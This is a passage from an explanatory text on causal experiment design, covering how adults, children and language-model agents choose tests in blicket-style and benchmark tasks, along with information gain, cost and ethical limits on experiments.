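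The third group shows that thinking up tests is not enough. Picking one of the 16 possible sets of objects at random would be right 6% of the time, so 12% is not much better than guessing. Confusion may be part of the reason, because a result is hard to interpret next to a test it doesn't belong to.

The number of tests also varied between learners. With four objects, no strategy can guarantee the answer in fewer than five tests. The table shows how many tests learners used when they solved an AND machine.

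| Learner | Average tests when successful |
|---|---|
| Adults who chose their tests | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 12.0 (one success) |

The six best adults needed 8.5 tests on average. DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini used fewer in their successful attempts, but they often failed, possibly because they stopped testing too early.

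### Can AI agents design the experiments they need?

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 language models a budget for buying observations and more expensive experiments. The language models had to find the direct causes of an outcome and estimate the effect of each. The variables had meaningless names, so the language models couldn't rely on prior knowledge.

Finding direct causes takes more than changing one variable at a time. Turning the knob on the gas grill changes the flame, but only through the gas. To check that the knob has no direct effect, someone has to turn it while holding the gas level fixed. Liu and colleagues call this a controlled experiment.

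When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 results from controlled experiments, it found the exact set of direct causes in 14 of 15 tasks, compared with 9 of 15 when the experiments left the other variables free. But it rarely ran controlled experiments itself. It ran none in 15 tasks even when the researchers showed it the causal graph and asked only for the strengths of the effects.

Across all the tasks with linear effects, Liu and colleagues traced 94.4% of the errors they could classify to experimental design, meaning that the agent hadn't run an experiment that could give a clear answer. For tasks with nonlinear effects, the share was 84.5%.

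A budget 125 times larger raised success on linear tasks from 17% to 78%, but agents ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of tasks. They now tested every variable, and most of the remaining errors came from failing to hold the others fixed while testing one. Limiting how much data an agent could buy at once raised the share of tasks with a controlled experiment from 22% to 73%, and success from 21% to 64%. Three models that had never run controlled experiments did so when given written instructions, and they then solved 87%, 73% and 40% of their tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved all of its tasks without instructions, so this is no longer a weakness of every AI model.

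The 94.4% figure also needs a large qualification because it ignores what agents could have learned from the observations they had bought. These tasks had no hidden causes, so comparing cases with the same values of the right variables was enough to find the answer. A simple program that did this succeeded 98.7% of the time with a fifth of the standard budget. When Liu and colleagues credited agents with that calculation wherever their data allowed it, the share of errors due to missing or weak evidence fell from about 94% to 31%. The agents did design experiments badly, but many also failed to analyze data they already had that would have made those experiments unnecessary.

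That shortcut isn't available in *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where some of the causes are hidden. *CausalGame* asked 30 language models to design drones that would survive a mission. Each model could test 200 drones in up to ten batches before submitting a final design. In one family of scenarios, working antennas give off signals that help the enemy find the drones. Strengthening the antenna therefore makes a drone less likely to survive, but it is a tempting choice because the surviving drones tend to have damaged antennas.

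The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached an average survival rate of 68.0%, compared with 78–85% for the best possible designs and 52% for random designs. Only 5–7% of attempts earned any credit for explaining the causes correctly. In the antenna scenarios, agents often failed to collect the evidence they needed. In 74% of attempts, they tried no more than two settings for at least one component. One Claude Opus 4.5 agent found a good antenna setting, with 70% survival, but then submitted a worse one.

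The game also provides some direct evidence about models that fit early results and then fail. Among designs that did well in the trials, those from agents that had understood the causes did 3 points better in the final test, while the others did 4.5 points worse.

Chen and colleagues did find that agents could design useful experiments in the simpler scenarios, and many improved on a mediocre starting design. When the researchers showed the agents an unbiased sample of drones, average survival rose from 63.8% to 72.5%. So *CausalGame* suggests that misleading evidence is as much of a problem as the choice of experiments. The 30 models it tested don't include GPT-6 Astra, which did so well on the other test.

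### When the true model is not on the list

Expected information gain is seriously limited because it measures progress only among the hypotheses the learner has listed. Suppose A lights the three-object machine unless C is there to block it. The learner has seen the machine light with A and B and stay dark with C. It now tries A alone, which lights the machine, and B alone, which doesn't. These were the best tests available, and together they removed all 2 bits of uncertainty. The learner is now certain that only A is active, so it wrongly expects A and C together to light the machine.

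The learner calculates that testing A with C would provide no information, because every hypothesis left on the list predicts the same result. One remedy is to reserve some probability for "something else". If the learner gives this 10%, and treats either result as equally likely in that case, the test has an expected information gain of about 0.19 bits, which may be enough to justify it if it is easy to run. A surprising result would then show that the learner needs to enlarge the hypothesis space, but not which new model to add.

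Children may do something like this without calculating. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022), 85 children aged four and five explored a machine with three objects. On average, they lit it within 24 seconds but kept playing for about three minutes. They repeated combinations and put the same objects on in a different order. These tests provide no new information to a learner who considers only AND and OR rules on a reliable machine. Kosoy and colleagues suggest that the children may have been considering other possibilities, such as that the order mattered. Their way of exploring had a drawback too, since they didn't always identify the active objects correctly.

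### Cost, ethics and what to do without an intervention

A less informative test can be the better choice if it costs much less. A test worth 0.5 bits for $2, for example, may be a better purchase than one worth 1 bit for $10. *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents* (Addanki, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2020) considers systems with hidden causes in which some variables cost more to change than others. Its method finds which variables influence which, directly or indirectly, for at most twice the lowest possible cost. *Budgeted Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2017) instead fixes the number of interventions and examines how much of the causal graph they can reveal. It notes that researchers can't always change several variables at once, for example when they switch off genes. That limit would rule out the plan that needs only six experiments for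 48 variables.

Some information also has no practical use. Someone who only wants to light the three-object machine can put A and B on it together, since this works under all four hypotheses. They need to find out which hypothesis is true only if A or B might be missing one day.

The best experiment is often unethical. Researchers can't make people smoke to see whether they get cancer, or withhold food from children to study malnutrition. Sometimes they don't need an experiment, because the rival models predict different patterns in ordinary observations. In Eberhardt's example of two models with three variables, telling them apart probably takes the fewest resources if researchers only observe. Researchers can also compare cases that have the same values of other causes, as the simple program did in *Causal Discovery Bench*. But Liu and colleagues point out that a hidden cause can make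 this comparison misleading when nobody can intervene.

Researchers can also look for cases that break the usual pattern. In one model of the walking and sleep survey, regular working hours caused both. To test it, researchers could look for people who have regular hours but don't walk. Asking people about their hours wouldn't be enough, because in that model everyone with regular hours walks and nobody else does. About 80% of the exceptions should sleep well if regular hours cause good sleep, and about 20% if walking does. If eight out of ten exceptions slept well, the evidence would favor working hours by about 4,000 to 1.

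Even then, researchers would have to ask why these people don't walk. A painful knee may keep people in and also make them sleep badly, which would make walking look more important for sleep than it is. People who stopped walking because the local park closed would be a better comparison, as long as the closure didn't affect their sleep in some other way.
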